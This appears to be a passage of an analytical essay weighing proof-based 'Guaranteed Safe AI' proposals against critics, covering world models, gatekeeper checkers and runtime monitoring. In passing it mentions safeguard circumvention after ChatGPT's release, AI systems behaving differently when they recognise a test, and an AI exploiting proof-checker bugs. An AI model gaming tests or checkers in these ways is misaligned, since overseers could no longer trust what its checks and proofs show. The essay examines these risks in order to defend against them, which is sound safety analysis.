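As a simplified example, suppose a driverless warehouse truck must never be moving when it touches a person. In the world model, the truck detects anyone within 10 metres and stops within two seconds and 3 metres, and people walk at no more than 2 metres per second. A person can cover at most 4 metres while the truck brakes, so the gap shrinks by at most 7 metres and the truck stops in time. But a person running at 5 metres per second covers 10 metres in the same time, and the proof no longer applies. A more cautious model would allow for runners, and the truck would then have to drive more slowly or detect people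 from farther away.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide such guarantees. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. A driverless car that covers a million miles safely probably has a low failure rate, but other drivers may behave more aggressively once they get used to such cars. An AI system might even recognize a test and behave differently during it. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a better theory of engineering later reduced failures to below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory, but engineers achieved the reduction with estimates and safety margins, not with proofs about everything that might happen to a bridge.

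Critics mainly doubt that anyone can build a good enough world model. Despite years of investment, driverless cars don't come with a proof that they won't crash. Biology is harder still. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell. A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless might have to cover its effects on a human body over years. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says such a proof would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

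Nora Ammann, who helped write the proposal, replied to the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann says that a model doesn't have to be exact as long as it is true. For example, knowing only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be enough to prove that a machine won't overheat. This is right in principle, since a model that allows for runners is still true if everyone walks. But a model broad enough to be true may be too broad to be useful, because a truck that allows for every possible human action could hardly move. In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible. Another commenter asked how anyone could make one of human psychology, to prove that an AI won't manipulate people. That may be the hardest case, since human reactions are harder to limit than running speed.

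Steve Omohundro, another co-author, answered the DNA objection in the same discussion with a narrower design. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and a "gatekeeper" program would stop a synthesis machine from making anything else. More generally, an AI could use any method to solve a problem, but it would have to supply a proof that its solution meets the rules. The gatekeeper would only have to check the proof, which is simple and takes little computation. This design avoids modelling the human body, but the proof shows only that the machine follows the list, so people's safety depends on whether the board chose the right sequences.

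Critics and supporters also disagree about how strong the guarantee has to be. Some critics say that supporters promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replies that the approach doesn't depend on this, and the proposal does accept an upper limit on the probability of harm. But a theorem that limits the probability to one in a hundred is as valid as one that limits it to one in a billion. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark says that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. Such a law would also have to specify which bounds are good enough.

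Ammann also recommends monitoring the AI while it runs, and switching to a trusted backup if events don't fit the world model. Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. That seems wrong, because the guarantee depends on the world model, and monitoring can show when the model is false. Chapar's developers would have benefited from a warning that the network was losing messages. Hatfield-Dodds's objection to the word "guaranteed" is stronger, because the word suggests more than a proof about a model can deliver. One researcher who works on the approach agreed in the comments that the name doesn't suit one layer of protection among several.

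Hatfield-Dodds also called the approach "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. A defender replied that the proposal was less than a year old and that funded projects would put it to the test. Publications since then are still largely about plans and obstacles:

- *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists safety by design as a research priority, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct".
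- *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that AI systems learn world models that a verifier can analyse. It cites research on learned models with a measurable error, which could show how far the second of the five questions is from a "yes".
- Yu (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, reviews 163 works and warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. Errors in observation, memory, planning or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

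### What cheaper proofs would change

In early 2025 Omohundro expected AI to make theorem proving and verified software widely available. AI systems have since become much better at writing proofs that a computer can check. Tegmark's talk includes a small example of how this could help with neural networks. A network learned to add numbers, and an automated tool turned what it had learned into ordinary code. The researchers then used the programming language Dafny to prove that the code adds all numbers correctly, not just those in the training data.

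AI can also write the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, is "vibe-coded", meaning that people told an AI what they wanted and the AI wrote the code. It solved 3,108 problems, and the report lists no errors for it. These results don't prove that Vibecheck is correct, and one of its developers, Stanley Bak, helped write the report.

If proofs took less work, they would help most with the fourth question, whether the code matches the proof. Developers could prove that a training program adds the noise its privacy accounting assumes, or that the warehouse truck brakes when it should. This would also help with the fifth question, because developers could realistically verify shim layers, where 11 of the 16 bugs were.

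They would help much less with the other three. No proof can show that a specification expresses what people want, or that nobody will run in the warehouse. An AI might prove a tighter bound on the same risk, as better accounting did for ε, but people would still have to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

Turning a network into verified code also works only for tasks that someone can write down as an algorithm. The Singapore Consensus gives the example of a physicist who could probably program a rocket's steering but not how they recognize their own mother. Omohundro accepts that direct verification probably won't be practical for transformers, the kind of network behind current chat models, so the gatekeeper checks a model's proposals rather than its weights.

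Bugs in a proof checker are more dangerous when an AI writes the proofs, because an AI that keeps trying until the checker accepts might find a bug instead of a valid proof. IronFleet's faulty tool would have accepted anything the AI submitted. A small, separate checker reduces this risk, and Ladner and colleagues hope future competitions will require verifiers to supply proofs.

Verification also has a limit that would remain even if proofs were easier to produce. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of a case by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. The paper proves that any fixed verification system that never approves a violation has a level of complexity above which it fails to certify cases that do follow the rules. A gatekeeper that relied on such a system would block some safe actions, but it would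 not let unsafe ones through. The theorem therefore limits a gatekeeper's usefulness more than its safety, and ordinary useful actions may well stay below the complexity limit.

### For and against trusting a proof

The privacy record gives sceptics of formal guarantees about AI a strong argument. The basic theorem of DP-SGD has held up, but almost everything else that the privacy guarantee depends on has failed in some case. Certified robustness and verified software have similar records. A proof about an AI's effects on the world would need many more assumptions than any of these, so it could fail in more ways.

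But researchers could find these failures because the claims were precise. No test result can disprove a vague claim, such as a company's statement that it "takes privacy seriously". Tramèr and colleagues could refute the claimed ε of 0.21 with an experiment, and Voráček and Hein could repair randomized smoothing because they knew exactly what it was supposed to guarantee.

The second argument seems stronger, but it supports trust only in claims that outsiders have been able to check. It also depends on having time to correct mistakes. Researchers took from 2016 to 2024 to show how large the error from shuffling could be. A delay that is acceptable for correcting a keyboard model's ε might be too long for correcting a safety proof for an AI that controls dangerous equipment.

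One important weakness in the comparison with privacy is that "harm" has no agreed definition. Differential privacy, by contrast, limits a single, simple quantity and requires no model of the world or opinion about which results are bad. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither harm nor causation is easy to define mathematically, and suggest using several specifications at once or a separate definition for each setting.

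Testing is easier for privacy too. An auditor can plant a harmless canary in the training data and retrain the model, but nobody can safely measure how often an AI would cause a disaster by giving it the chance. The privacy record is therefore a useful guide for narrow properties, such as whether a machine makes only the DNA sequences on a list, but much weaker evidence about whether anyone could prove that a general-purpose AI will never harm people.
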